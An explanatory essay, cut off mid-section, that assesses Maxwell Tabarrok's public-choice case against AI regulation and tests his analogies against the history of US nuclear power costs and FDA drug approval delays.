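# Maxwell Tabarrok on AI Regulation and the Lessons of Nuclear Power and Drug Approval

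## What does Maxwell Tabarrok argue about AI regulation?

Maxwell Tabarrok is an economics doctoral student at Harvard and writes the newsletter *Maximum Progress*, which covers economics, mathematics, philosophy, history and technology, according to his forum profile, *Maxwell Tabarrok*. Before his doctorate, he worked as a research assistant at the University of Virginia and interned at the Charter Cities Institute and the libertarian Cato Institute, according to *Maxwell Tabarrok*, a page of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that has published him. He told the Roots of Progress Institute, for its page *Max Tabarrok*, that he came to his subject after observing that humanity has grown immensely richer since the Industrial Revolution and that poor policy has lately slowed that growth. He is a different person from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who writes the blog *Marginal Revolution*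 with Tyler Cowen, according to the Mercatus Center's page *Alex Tabarrok*. Alex Tabarrok has made related arguments about drug approval and nuclear power, but he did not write the essay on AI.

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, published on 22 April 2024, Tabarrok (2024) argued that fear of AI is not in itself a reason to want governments in charge of it. The essay drew long replies on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where many readers believe that advanced AI could kill everyone and want laws to prevent it.

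Tabarrok's reasoning comes from public choice, the economic study of officials and voters as people who respond to their own incentives. Economists in this tradition worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms or groups it oversees instead of the public. They worry especially about licensing, which bars a product from sale or use until a government body permits it. A licensing official can err by allowing something harmful (an error of commission) or by blocking or delaying something beneficial (an error of omission). Officials take the blame for errors of commission, whose victims can be identified. Critics of drug regulation use the term "invisible graveyard" for the victims of errors of omission, the unidentifiable people who died because regulation delayed or prevented a product that would have saved them.

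Tabarrok made his case about drugs and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in other essays, between December 2023 and February 2024. The AI essay does not mention the FDA. Its only reference to the idea behind the invisible graveyard is a passing mention of "omission bias", the habit of judging harm done by acting more severely than equal harm done by failing to act.

Tabarrok divides the dangers of AI into misuse, where people use AI as a dangerous tool, and misalignment, where AI acts against human interests. He expects governments to treat misuse like the risks of any other technology, with some reasonable rules and many costly ones. In April 2024, he wrote that misalignment was outside every government's "Overton window", the range of policies that politicians are willing to consider. That was too strong even then. Oliver Sourbut, who worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute, replied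 within a week that the institute was considering both kinds of threat. But studying misalignment is not the same as regulating it, and Sourbut called the situation "contingent and precious", which suggests he did not think governments would address misalignment by default.

### Short-sighted governments and far-sighted farmers

Tabarrok's argument starts from the claim that politicians give less weight to losses that fall on people who cannot vote for them, which he develops more fully in *Why Governments Can't be Trusted to Protect the Long-run Future* (2023). An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. A coal plant in West Virginia, for example, pays for its fuel but not for the dirty air in the valleys around it. The government draws votes and taxes from both the plant and its neighbours, so it has reason to tax the pollution. It has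 less reason when the smoke drifts across a border, because foreigners do not vote, and even less when the damage falls on people who are not yet born. Public debt is his clearest example, since it moves costs directly from present voters to future ones. Climate policy is a less clear example. He concedes that politicians talk about the climate constantly, but the United States has no carbon tax, and both it and Europe subsidise fossil fuels.

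In the 2024 essay, Tabarrok applies this to existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or its prospects. Nearly all the loss would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so he expects governments to ignore the risk.

But a national government's own share of such a loss would still be enormous. For the United States alone, a one per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone means an expected loss of more than three million people, and officials and their families are in the same danger as everyone else. Seth Herd made a similar point on LessWrong. He said that officials care about their children and grandchildren, but that few of them had yet understood the argument about extinction, so nobody knew how they would respond once they did. On the Effective Altruism Forum, David Mathers asked why, if governments reliably neglect safety, a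 member of President Biden's cabinet had just picked Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, for a senior post at the US government's AI safety body. Tabarrok did not answer him in the thread. A single appointment is weak evidence of how a government will behave over decades, but Tabarrok's premise seems to fit slow harms like debt much better than a disaster that voters fear within their own lifetimes.

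The LessWrong user cousin_it asked why anyone should trust firms, which care about the next quarter's profit, if governments cannot see past the next election. Tabarrok answered with an example he had first used in 2023. A farmer about to retire could exhaust the soil for a few last big harvests, but he plans to sell the farm, and a buyer will pay only for future harvests. If the land earns $10,000 a year and buyers want a 5 per cent return, it sells for $200,000. If he halves those earnings by ruining the soil, it sells for $100,000, and he bears the loss even though he will no longer be farming the land. An elected official near the end of a term has no similar asset to sell and so lacks this incentive.

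This is a good answer to the charge that firms think only in quarters, but it applies much less well to AI. The price of a farm reflects the damage done to it because the damage stays on the farm. In a comment on *Why Governments Can't be Trusted to Protect the Long-run Future*, a reader had already objected that a harm the market prices into one owner's property is not an externality, and that nobody has much incentive to stop climate change because nobody bears a significant part of the damage. AI catastrophe resembles climate change in this respect. If a company worth a trillion dollars had a product with a one per cent chance of killing everyone, its shareholders would stand to lose about ten billion dollars in expectation. The share price might well reflect that loss, but it would not reflect the lives of the other eight billion people.

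Cousin_it replied that the argument "proves too much", because if elected representatives followed only self-interest, they would all obey the highest bidder and democracy would be pointless. Tabarrok had granted that firms' incentives are "very misaligned in important ways" and said the question was whether government could be relied on to improve them. That is a fair question, but the farm example does not help answer it.

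### Weapons, reactors and military AI

Tabarrok uses nuclear technology to discuss how governments also compete with one another by force. He argues that rules for private AI companies will not stop governments from using AI in weapons, policing and propaganda. He points to drone warfare in Ukraine and Israel and to the US military's contracts with the defence-technology companies Palantir and Anduril. He says governments will also train larger models for their own purposes, perhaps with less skill or interest in safety than private companies. The same rules will slow civilian AI. Regulation may well slow AI overall, which people who fear AI may welcome, but the uses he calls "most dystopian" will advance relative to the rest.

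Tabarrok supports this with only four sentences on nuclear technology. He writes that governments regulated it strictly but still raced each other to build the most dangerous weapons in history, while their crackdown on civilian use left a power industry that is "worse than stagnant". He gives no dates or costs, and he does not name the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has licensed US civilian reactors since the mid-1970s. He did name it in a comment collected on his Progress Forum page, *Maxwell Tabarrok*, where he asked whether a progress-minded commissioner could improve the prospects of nuclear power, and suggested that if so, getting the right person appointed might be "even tractable". That suggestion is odd given his view that incentives determine what governments do, and it is close to the point Mathers made about Christiano.

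Whatever caused the decline of nuclear power, the order of events fits the parallel with AI poorly. The United States dropped atomic bombs in 1945, more than a decade before its first commercial reactors produced electricity, so strict rules for reactors cannot have started the arms race. The history does support a weaker claim, that a government can tightly restrict its civilian nuclear industry while building warheads.

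Mathers accepted that much but argued that the fear of military AI is no reason to leave AI companies unregulated, because regulating companies and funding military AI are separate decisions. A state can leave OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic alone and still spend heavily on military AI, or it can restrict them and spend nothing on it. Mathers added that commercial laboratories do much of the basic science, so a law that slowed them would also slow the military, whether or not the government intended it.

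Tabarrok can reply that he claimed only a *relative* speed-up. Suppose a law delays civilian AI by two years and military AI by one. Military AI then gains a year on civilian AI, as he predicts, but it still arrives a year later than it would have without the law. Someone who fears military AI might gladly accept that outcome. The relative gain is dangerous only if civilian AI would have protected people against military AI.

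Tabarrok had made a similar argument two years earlier, in a 2022 essay on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that continued invention will at some point produce a technology that devastates civilisation by default, unless the world first becomes much better governed. Tabarrok replied that dangerous inventions usually have antidotes, as vaccines are an antidote to engineered viruses, and that a government trying to hold back the danger will often hold back the antidote too. His nuclear example in that essay was more specific than the one in 2024. Lasers can enrich uranium cheaply, for power stations or for bombs. If the United States or the United Nations banned the method, companies like GE and Hitachi would obey but North Korea and Iran would not, so the ban would hinder peaceful users most.

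He was already applying this distrust to AI. He thought a government would first have to care about the risk, then resist the armed forces and large companies that wanted rules to suit themselves, and then write rules precise enough to slow dangerous research without slowing safety research. He doubted that it would do any of these. But he also conceded that agreements and monitoring had restrained nuclear weapons, and that moderate international policing of the riskiest technologies might do some good. The 2024 essay leaves out these concessions, as well as the argument about antidotes that it needs to support its claim about military AI. As the essay stands, Mathers has the stronger argument in this exchange.

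### Organised groups and the Senate hearing

The third incentive, the one public choice is best known for, is that small groups with a lot at stake organise, while large groups with a little at stake do not. *Why Governments Can't be Trusted to Protect the Long-run Future* illustrates this with the sugar lobby. If a policy takes $100 million from the public and gives $80 million of it to a few hundred producers, the country is $20 million poorer. Each American loses about 33 cents and does not notice, but the producers will spend millions to keep the policy.

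Tabarrok expects copyright holders, drivers' unions and professional lobbies to play the sugar producers' role in AI regulation. His evidence is the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the May 2023 Senate hearing at which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified. Senator Klobuchar asked about royalties for local news, and Senator Blackburn about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. Senator Graham kept returning to Section 230, a law on internet platforms' liability, despite repeated reminders that it did not apply. Senator Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind.

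Tabarrok draws two lessons from the hearing. The first, which few of his critics would dispute, is that politicians look after organised interests. The second is that advocates who frighten politicians about AI make it easier for them to do whatever they already wanted to do. The hearing is weak evidence for the second lesson, because it shows what senators asked about, and Tabarrok names no law that came out of it.

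A commenter called Mjreard thought Tabarrok had compared the wrong things. In Mjreard's view, organised groups will shape AI policy whether or not safety advocates take part, so the choice is between bad policy with a few good additions and bad policy without them. Mjreard gave the example of Germany's spending on solar research in the early 2000s, which brought large benefits for the climate. Germany's energy policy as a whole may have been poor, but the people who pushed for solar did not have to support the restrictions on nuclear power that came with it. Mjreard saw advocates of narrow rules against catastrophe as one more organised group, competing with the selfish ones. If Tabarrok's model of politics is right, competing this way may be the only strategy that works.

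Tabarrok replied, "Yes that's fair," but maintained that even specific advocacy mostly relies on fear of AI, which other people can use to promote bad policies. This is a much narrower claim than the title of his essay makes. It replaces a general case against regulation with the question of how much bad law a given campaign causes for each good rule it wins, and neither he nor Mjreard had figures for that.

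### When advocates win: the environmental law of 1970

His strongest evidence that successful advocacy can backfire is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires US agencies to review the environmental effects of their decisions. Tabarrok treats the environmental movement of the 1970s as a reasonable upper limit on what AI safety advocates could hope to achieve. It won powerful laws that served no obvious government interest and often hindered the government itself. But the movement lost control of those laws, and half a century later, he argues, they obstruct the move away from fossil fuels. By his account, NEPA has exemptions for oil and gas but none for solar or wind farms, and for highways but none for high-speed rail. Established interests also adapted to the rules better than newcomers did, and the paperwork burdens a young firm like Terraform Industries more than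 it burdens Shell.

NEPA is Tabarrok's closest parallel to AI policy, much closer than nuclear power, because he says many safety proposals would subject AI models to permitting much as NEPA does construction projects. The parallel is a little loose, since NEPA requires an agency to study a project's consequences before deciding on it but does not itself forbid harmful projects, whereas an AI licence could be refused because a model is dangerous. But his argument that fixed compliance costs protect large incumbents would apply to a licence at least as well as to an environmental review.

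Trevor Levin did not dispute this, but objected that it supports the claim that governments will regulate AI badly by default, while the title says that regulation, and by implication asking for it, is unsafe. Tabarrok answered that he had made both claims. He said NEPA shows advocates getting the specific powers they asked for and then losing them to the usual incentives, and the Altman hearing shows fear spilling over into other policies. Levin replied that predicting the fate of AI rules from NEPA requires showing that such failures are either more relevant to AI or more numerous than successes like the Clean Air Act, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting, and the bans on leaded petrol and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Levin added that advocates of worse rules will keep lobbying even if safety advocates don't.

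Tabarrok did not reply to that in the thread, but he later conceded part of the point. In *Most Externalities are Solved with Technology, Not Coordination*, Tabarrok (2025) argued that inventions usually do more than laws to remove harms of this kind. Pittsburgh's air, for example, cleared mainly because natural gas and diesel replaced coal, and only partly because of a 1941 smoke ordinance that the city did not begin to enforce until 1947. He then listed leaded petrol as a counterexample. Technology had supplied the catalytic converter, but he accepted that government emissions rules were "a necessary push" and had spared the country decades of lead pollution. A commenter, titotal, said much the same about CFCs and added that solar panels, which Mjreard had also used as an example, became cheap after decades of publicly funded research and subsidies.

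NEPA still serves as a warning that a rule requiring every developer to complete a long procedure can end up protecting the firms best able to afford it, and that legislators may be unable to fix the rule later. It does not establish how often this happens. The laws on lead and CFCs differ from NEPA because they named a substance and removed it, and an AI rule could resemble either model depending on how legislators write it. Herd, who thought Tabarrok might be right that regulation would make matters worse, asked for this kind of detail about particular rules and their likely results. Elsewhere in the LessWrong thread, Daniel Kokotajlo, Richard Ngo and Matthew Barnett argued over whether strict regulation could bring on a catastrophe and whether a one-year pause in AI development would be worthwhile.

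### His writing on AI since 2024

Tabarrok's later work on AI addresses other topics. In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, from early 2025, he argued that people will still earn wages even if machines can do every human task, because machines will have limits and will gain by specialising and trading with people. Critics answered that having some work does not guarantee a living wage. In August 2025, in IFP's *A Million-Peptide Database to Defeat Antibiotic Resistance*, he proposed that the National Institutes of Health spend up to about $350 million over five years testing a million peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Researchers could use the results to train AI models to find new treatments for resistant infections. He argues that private firms will not do this because anyone can copy a dataset once it is public.

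Tabarrok thinks governments can do some useful things about technology, since he has asked a federal agency for $350 million. The proposal fits what he wrote in 2022, when he preferred governments to speed up good inventions instead of banning dangerous ones, arguing that a mistaken subsidy does less harm than a mistaken ban. His position on regulation itself is the one he took in April 2024, more than two years before the White House's June 2026 executive order on the most capable AI models, and before the Cato Institute (2026) warned that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that were out of political favour.

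## Did regulation cause the decline of nuclear power in the United States?

Regulation almost certainly made American reactors more expensive, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the increase. Badly managed construction, slow growth in electricity demand and competition from gas also hurt nuclear power. Maxwell Tabarrok discusses none of this in his short passage on nuclear power. Alex Tabarrok (2026) made the argument in more detail in *No Doing, No Learning*, where he wrote that construction costs for early US demonstration reactors fell 81 per cent between 1954 and 1968, but rose 187 per cent for the reactors that utilities began between 1967 and 1972.

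Both figures are for "overnight" cost, which excludes interest during construction. A 2022 article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* gives almost the same increase, 190 per cent, for 48 reactors that utilities started building in 1967 or later and finished before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Much of this debate relies on data from Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, who collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Those reactors make up 58 per cent of all reactors ever built, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

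The rise in costs is better evidence than the fall. In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected that the demonstration reactors had capacities of tens of megawatts, or a couple of hundred at most, so they reveal little about the 1,000-megawatt plants of the 1970s. Between 1964 and 1967, utilities bought plants of 600 to 800 megawatts under turnkey contracts, in which a supplier agrees to deliver a finished plant for a set price. A supplier trying to win a new market may set that price below what the plant costs to build. If suppliers did this, part of the later increase came from utilities starting to pay the full cost of construction.

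The NRC cannot have started the increase, because it did not exist when utilities began those reactors. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress separated the two jobs, and the NRC opened in 1975. Many of the reactors were still under construction then and needed the new agency's approval before they could run. The AEC had its own safety rules, though, so regulation could still have started the increase.

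### Delays and changing rules

Licensing delays are expensive because a utility borrows heavily long before it sells any electricity. If it borrowed $1 billion at 8 per cent on the first day, it would owe $1.47 billion after five years and $2.16 billion after ten. Overnight cost excludes this interest, and Koomey and colleagues consider that a serious fault in the data. The omission is a problem for both sides, because if regulators caused the delays, overnight cost understates the expense of regulation.

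In the 1971 *Calvert Cliffs* case, a federal court ordered the AEC to fully review the environmental effects of reactors under NEPA, the law that Maxwell Tabarrok uses as a warning about AI rules. Alex Tabarrok says this decision, and later the reaction to Three Mile Island, made costs rise faster and slowed construction further.

The rules could also change while a utility was building a plant. In the worst cases, according to the Cato Institute article, crews had to redo large amounts of work to meet a new standard. There were good reasons for some of the new standards. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned a room containing the cables for several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. The NRC responded with fire rules that the industry has called excessive ever since. Cato is libertarian and has no obvious reason to go easy on regulators, but its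 article concludes that it is hard to separate the effects of regulation from those of bad management, and that nobody knows whether the expensive safety measures are worth what they cost.

### ALARA and the 2026 proposal

US rules limit radiation doses to 5 rem a year for nuclear workers and 0.1 rem a year for members of the public. A chest X-ray gives about 0.01 rem. ALARA requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even below these limits.

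ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, the assumption that any dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Under this model, if a dose of 100 rem raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by 5 percentage points, 1 rem raises it by 0.05 points and 0.1 rem by 0.005 points. That last increase is too small to measure. As the NRC explains in its proposal, about 20 per cent of Americans will die of solid cancers anyway, and no realistic study could tell 20 per cent from 20.005 per cent. Among survivors of the atomic bombs, risk is proportional to dose down to roughly 10 rem, but below that the effect is too small to see clearly, so regulators extrapolate from higher doses.

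If every dose does some harm, there is always a case for a little more shielding. Critics say this reasoning lets required spending rise until nuclear power loses any price advantage. For example, if a new reactor could sell electricity for 6 cents a kilowatt-hour while coal power costs 10 cents, another cent's worth of precautions looks affordable and therefore reasonable. So does the next cent's worth, until nuclear power costs 10 cents as well.

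The NRC's own guidance instead compares the cost of a precaution with the radiation it prevents, regardless of what coal costs. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, reports that the agency gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable limit. One person-rem is a dose of 1 rem to one person, or of 0.1 rem to each of ten people. With the risk assumed above, the limit is about $10 million for each death prevented, close to what other US agencies use. But the critics' complaint has some basis in practice. The NRC says that operators' own spending benchmarks vary widely and are generally well above its figure, and it complains of subjective rules and inconsistent enforcement. An operator may prefer overspending to arguing with an inspector about what is reasonable.

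In July 2026 the NRC proposed to replace ALARA with a requirement for stricter precautions as doses get closer to the limits. President Trump had ordered the agency in May 2025 to reconsider both ALARA and the no-threshold model. The NRC kept the main dose limits, and it kept the model because it found no replacement ready for use. In 2021 it had rejected petitions to abandon the model and ALARA, on the grounds that ALARA required only reasonable measures. It still describes ALARA that way, but now says that people have often applied such standards "without a reasonable stopping point".

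The agency considered clarifying the word "reasonable" but decided that this would probably not settle the matter, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). McDermott (2026), in *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal*, reports that Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists would rather improve ALARA than abolish it, and says it already allows trade-offs. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave McDermott an example of how those trade-offs can go wrong. Workers who wear full protective gear and respirators against airborne radioactivity move more slowly, and the heat may harm them more than a small dose would. But Higley also worried about losing ALARA while keeping the 5-rem limit for workers, since the international recommendation is an average of 2 rem a year.

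The NRC estimates that its proposal would save the industry about $9.53 million a year, which is only about $100,000 per reactor even if all of it went to the country's roughly 95 power reactors. This doesn't show that ALARA mattered little, because the estimate doesn't measure what ALARA added to the cost of existing plants, let alone the value of reactors that nobody built because of it. The estimate covers the whole package of changes, not just ALARA, and includes everyone the NRC licenses to use radioactive material, such as hospitals and universities. Existing licensees would already comply with the new rule and would not have to change anything, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). Earlier licensing decisions that took ALARA into account would also stand, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

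It also doesn't measure the net benefit. In *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026), the Environmental Protection Network objects that the NRC's draft analysis lists increased exposure as a benefit and never calculates it. The rule could take effect in early 2027, according to ASNT, a society for industrial testing specialists. It will take years to find out whether the rule makes new reactors cheaper.

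### Lang's estimate of what the world lost

Alex Tabarrok's larger argument is that engineers improve a product by building it, so a regulator who blocks the first version also prevents the much better fifth version. His other example is genetically engineered microbes, which US officials decided in the 1980s to regulate under a law written for industrial chemicals. Researchers filed more than 240 applications between 1987 and 2018, but only a few led to approval for widespread use. He writes that with nuclear power, there are at least enough reactors to give some idea of the loss.

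He takes his estimate of that loss from *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (2017) by Peter Lang, a researcher at the Australian National University. Lang asked what would have happened if the early trends in cost and construction had continued until 2015. He found that nuclear power could have cost about a tenth of what it did, and that the additional electricity could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths, mainly by replacing coal. Alex Tabarrok calls these deaths an invisible graveyard and says the number is staggering "even if quartered".

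Lang's calculation uses a learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. If the learning rate is L and the starting cost is C₀, the cost after n doublings is

C = C₀ × (1 − L)ⁿ

If cost falls by a fraction L with each doubling of cumulative output, it falls to a tenth after n doublings, where (1 − L)ⁿ = 0.1 and so n = log(0.1) / log(1 − L). Lang estimated an early learning rate of 24 per cent for the countries he studied. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes about 8.4 doublings, or a 335-fold increase in cumulative output. At 10 per cent, it takes about 22 doublings, or an increase of nearly four million times. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports that published projections for nuclear power use rates between 1 and 10 per cent. Lang's rate is more than twice the top of that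 range.

Cumulative world nuclear capacity doubled just under four times after costs in the United States turned upwards, not 8.4 times. It grew from 32 gigawatts, where Lang puts the turning point, to 497 gigawatts by 2015. At 24 per cent per doubling, that growth would have cut costs only to about a third. Lang gets a tenth because he compares his projected cost for 2015, $433 per kilowatt, with the actual cost that year, about $4,022. His trend implies a cost of roughly $1,280 at the turning point. So about a threefold saving comes from avoiding the actual increase, and another threefold saving comes from further learning that he assumes.

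The assumption that costs would have kept falling at the early rate is hard to justify from a trend that began with small demonstration reactors. Lang sees no physical or technical reason why the trend should have ended, and he notes that the cost of US air travel fell by 27 per cent per doubling of experience between 1960 and 2013. Koomey and colleagues reject the idea of a single learning rate for nuclear power. Unlike solar panels, which factories can mass-produce, reactors are built on site under local laws and institutions, so experience in one country may be of limited use in another. The learning rate also depends on what counts as experience. In Lang's data, South Korea's rate is 33 per cent when he compares its costs with world capacity, but 12 per cent when he compares them with South Korea's own capacity.

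The number of deaths avoided depends mostly on how much nuclear capacity the world would have built. If it had kept adding 30 gigawatts a year after 1985, Lang estimates that it would have avoided 4.2 million deaths. To get 9.5 million, he assumes that construction kept accelerating as it had between 1960 and 1976. The world would then have had 2,366 gigawatts in operation in 2015, instead of 383, and would have replaced all of its coal-fired electricity and 76 per cent of its gas-fired electricity. Lang calls this unlikely. He also assumes that coal power causes 60 deaths per terawatt-hour. That figure comes from a blog, but it may not be too high, since he cites estimates of 77 for China and 99 for India.

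Alex Tabarrok goes further than Lang, adding that without the obstacles to nuclear power, climate change "would not be a problem today". Even in Lang's most optimistic scenario, nuclear power would have avoided only 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2015, less than a third of that year's global fossil fuel emissions.

The bigger difficulty is that Lang did not study why costs rose. He thought a likely root cause was growing public fear of nuclear power and the political and regulatory response to it, but he left the question to others. He estimated what the world lost because nuclear power stalled, whatever the reason. Alex Tabarrok treats this as an estimate of the losses caused by regulation, which would be right only if regulation were responsible for the entire stall.

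### Building sites, gas and weak demand

Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to separate the causes. They found that 72 per cent of the increase in the cost of a standard American plant between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering offices, supervisors and temporary buildings. In 1988, a government cost database had listed suspected causes, including rapid growth in safety rules, constant design changes, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and the resulting low morale. This list supports the case against regulation, but it does not measure how much each cause mattered.

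They measured the causes more directly by studying the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident. They attributed about 30 per cent of the increase in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on site. Research and design changes accounted for roughly another 30 per cent, and most of the rest came from a fall in productivity that safety rules did not directly cause. One survey found that skilled workers on nuclear projects were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, partly because of missing tools, crowded work areas and clashes between crews.

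Regulation probably caused more than 30 per cent of the increase in this building's cost, because some of the design changes were also meant to improve safety and the rules may have reduced productivity indirectly. The amount of material workers installed per hour dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, right after the Three Mile Island accident. But the building's direct costs are only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost, and the data begin in 1976, too late to explain the first large increase.

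Utilities also stopped building reactors for reasons other than higher costs. Koomey and colleagues say that 40 per cent of US nuclear cancellations came before Three Mile Island, and that the industry was already struggling with competition and unpredictable demand. In *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation*, transhumanist_atom_understander (2026) lists over-regulation, natural gas and stagnant demand as the three main problems, but admits that they are hard to rank.

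The attempted nuclear revival of the 2000s helps a little in ranking the causes. The NRC licensed fourteen reactors, but utilities completed only two, with heavy support from government loans. The owners of two others, in South Carolina, abandoned them in 2017 after spending $9 billion. A license was clearly not enough to get a reactor built. Fracking had made gas cheap, and electricity generation stopped growing after the 2008 financial crisis. According to the Cato Institute article, nuclear power at recent Western construction costs would need a carbon tax of more than $200 a tonne to compete with the most efficient gas plants. Regulation could still have contributed by raising those construction costs, which neither cheap gas nor weak demand explains very well.

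### France, South Korea and China

Costs also rose in France, Canada and West Germany, though less steeply, which suggests that American regulation was not the whole explanation. Koomey and colleagues think the usual French figures understate the country's overnight costs by €10 billion out of €83 billion. Lang suggests that the United States may have influenced the other countries, since their costs began rising two to four years later. France still built enough reactors to get about three-quarters of its electricity from them by 1989. It had little reason to build many more, since its reactors ran at an average of only 61 per cent of capacity in 1988, according to transhumanist_atom_understander.

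The best evidence that costs did not have to rise is South Korea, where construction costs fell continuously. The Breakthrough Institute notes that the country began with imported reactors and left design, construction and operation to a single utility. But the cost figures come from that utility and have not been independently audited. *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (2025), an article in *Nature*, reports that China has also halved its construction costs since 2000, and credits domestic supply chains, standard designs, coordinated regulation and long-term policy. Cheap labour helps in both countries, and their nuclear plants still cost two to three times as much per unit of capacity as their coal plants.

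Both countries regulate their reactors, so regulation does not have to make costs rise. Their success gives some support to Alex Tabarrok's view that an industry learns by building. But the United States had plenty of practice too. Eash-Gates and colleagues examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity. In three of the four standard reactor designs they studied, the first plant was the cheapest. Americans kept building at least until the late 1970s, so "no doing, no learning" does not describe those years, though unstable regulation may be part of the reason they failed to learn.

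### The nuclear story in AI debates

People leave out most of this detail when they use nuclear power as a warning about AI. Ulrik Horn has complained that podcast discussions reduce the history to a claim that regulation killed nuclear power and would do the same to AI. He thought this was misleading and suspected that the way electricity markets pay for reliable power mattered more. Someone replied that the short version was simplified but basically correct, because over-regulation had played a huge part in making nuclear power uncompetitive, even if it was not the only cause. They added that what went wrong is a separate question from how to make nuclear power competitive now.

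Horn accepted that rules which changed during construction could have been a serious obstacle, and said he would defer to experts on the history. But he doubted that AI would follow the same path. For that to happen, changing rules would have to interrupt the training of large models and make AI uncompetitive, and skilled people would have to leave, so that removing the rules later could not revive the industry. He thought nuclear power was probably much harder to restart than AI or pharmaceuticals, and that medicine offered better examples of regulation holding back progress, such as slow vaccine development.

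## What does drug approval show about the cost of caution?

Ulrik Horn had a point when he said that medicine offers better examples than nuclear power, because researchers can sometimes estimate how many people died waiting for a drug. Slow approval has almost certainly cost lives in the United States. But Maxwell Tabarrok uses these deaths to argue against one rule, the requirement that companies prove a drug works before selling it, and his most striking examples concern other parts of the approval process.

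Until Congress added the efficacy requirement in 1962, companies had to satisfy the FDA only that a drug was safe. Tabarrok made his fullest case for returning to that standard in a 2024 reply to Alex Telford, another blogger who writes about progress. He argued that the FDA predictably asks for too much evidence, because nobody blames it for good drugs that it delays or that companies abandon when approval costs too much. He would keep basic safety testing and checks on ingredients. A company could skip the efficacy trials, but its drug would have to carry a big red warning label.

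His earlier position was less clear. In *Contra Scott on Abolishing the FDA* (2023), Tabarrok answered Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who wanted to leave the FDA's structure alone and let more products count as supplements or experimental drugs. Tabarrok proposed instead to "restrict the FDA’s mandatory authority to labeling", which taken literally would end compulsory safety testing as well as efficacy testing. A commenter accused him of switching between opposing both requirements and opposing only the efficacy rule, and he replied that he was arguing only against the efficacy rule. He settles that question in the 2024 version, but doesn't specify how much testing counts as "basic".

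### Three weeks in 2020

Pfizer sent the FDA the final trial data for its Covid-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020, and the agency authorised the vaccine on 11 December. Tabarrok says each week of delay caused at least 4,000 deaths, or 12,000 over the three weeks. That figure is too low as a count of everyone who died of Covid-19 in that period, since the disease was killing more than 10,000 Americans a week by then.

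But earlier approval would not have saved everyone who died during the delay. To save 12,000 people, the FDA would have had to move the whole vaccination campaign forward by three weeks, and production limited the campaign's pace that winter. Governments had ordered billions of doses by September, as Tabarrok says, but manufacturers had made only a small fraction of them. The first American shipment was about 2.9 million doses. Moving just those doses forward would have saved 12,000 people only if about one recipient in 240 would otherwise have caught a fatal infection in those three weeks. Nursing-home residents faced roughly that risk, but health workers were also among the first to be vaccinated. Saving a few thousand lives seems more likely, unless nearly all the early doses had gone to nursing homes.

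That is still a terrible loss for three weeks of review. But Pfizer had already finished its efficacy trial, so the remedy for this delay is a faster review. The FDA can provide that without dropping the requirement. Under a voucher scheme it announced in 2025, the final review of some drugs takes one or two months instead of ten to twelve, according to the Cato Institute.

Tabarrok's other date, July 2020, is more relevant to his proposal. By then the vaccine had done well in early human trials and in experiments that exposed vaccinated monkeys to the virus. He thinks the extra information the FDA waited for did not justify the tens of thousands of deaths caused by the delay. The economist Casey Mulligan estimated that even a half-year delay in Covid-19 vaccines cost the United States about $1 trillion, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Yet in July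 nobody knew how well the vaccine protected people, and few doses were available. The July date best supports letting volunteers take the risk and building factories sooner.

In *Contra Scott on Abolishing the FDA*, Tabarrok compares the three-week delay with thalidomide, a nausea drug that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. He estimates that the delay caused at least 10,000 deaths and concludes that a routine FDA delay did more damage than the worst drug disaster in history. But the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market, so most of those children were born elsewhere. Nobody knows how many American children the agency spared. The Timmerman Report's *Defend the FDA* (2025) complains that nobody notices when the FDA succeeds. This is a fair answer to the argument about an invisible graveyard, since the people a regulator saves are invisible too. Thalidomide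 is weaker support for the efficacy rule, however, because the FDA blocked the drug before that rule existed.

### Strep A and off-label prescriptions

Tabarrok also describes a much longer delay, in research on vaccines against Strep A bacteria. He says the FDA shut down this research for thirty years because of an uncontrolled study of 21 people, although earlier trials with tens of thousands of participants had gone well. Strep A kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide, or about 15 million over thirty years. A vaccine would have prevented only some of those deaths, and only after someone had developed one that worked.

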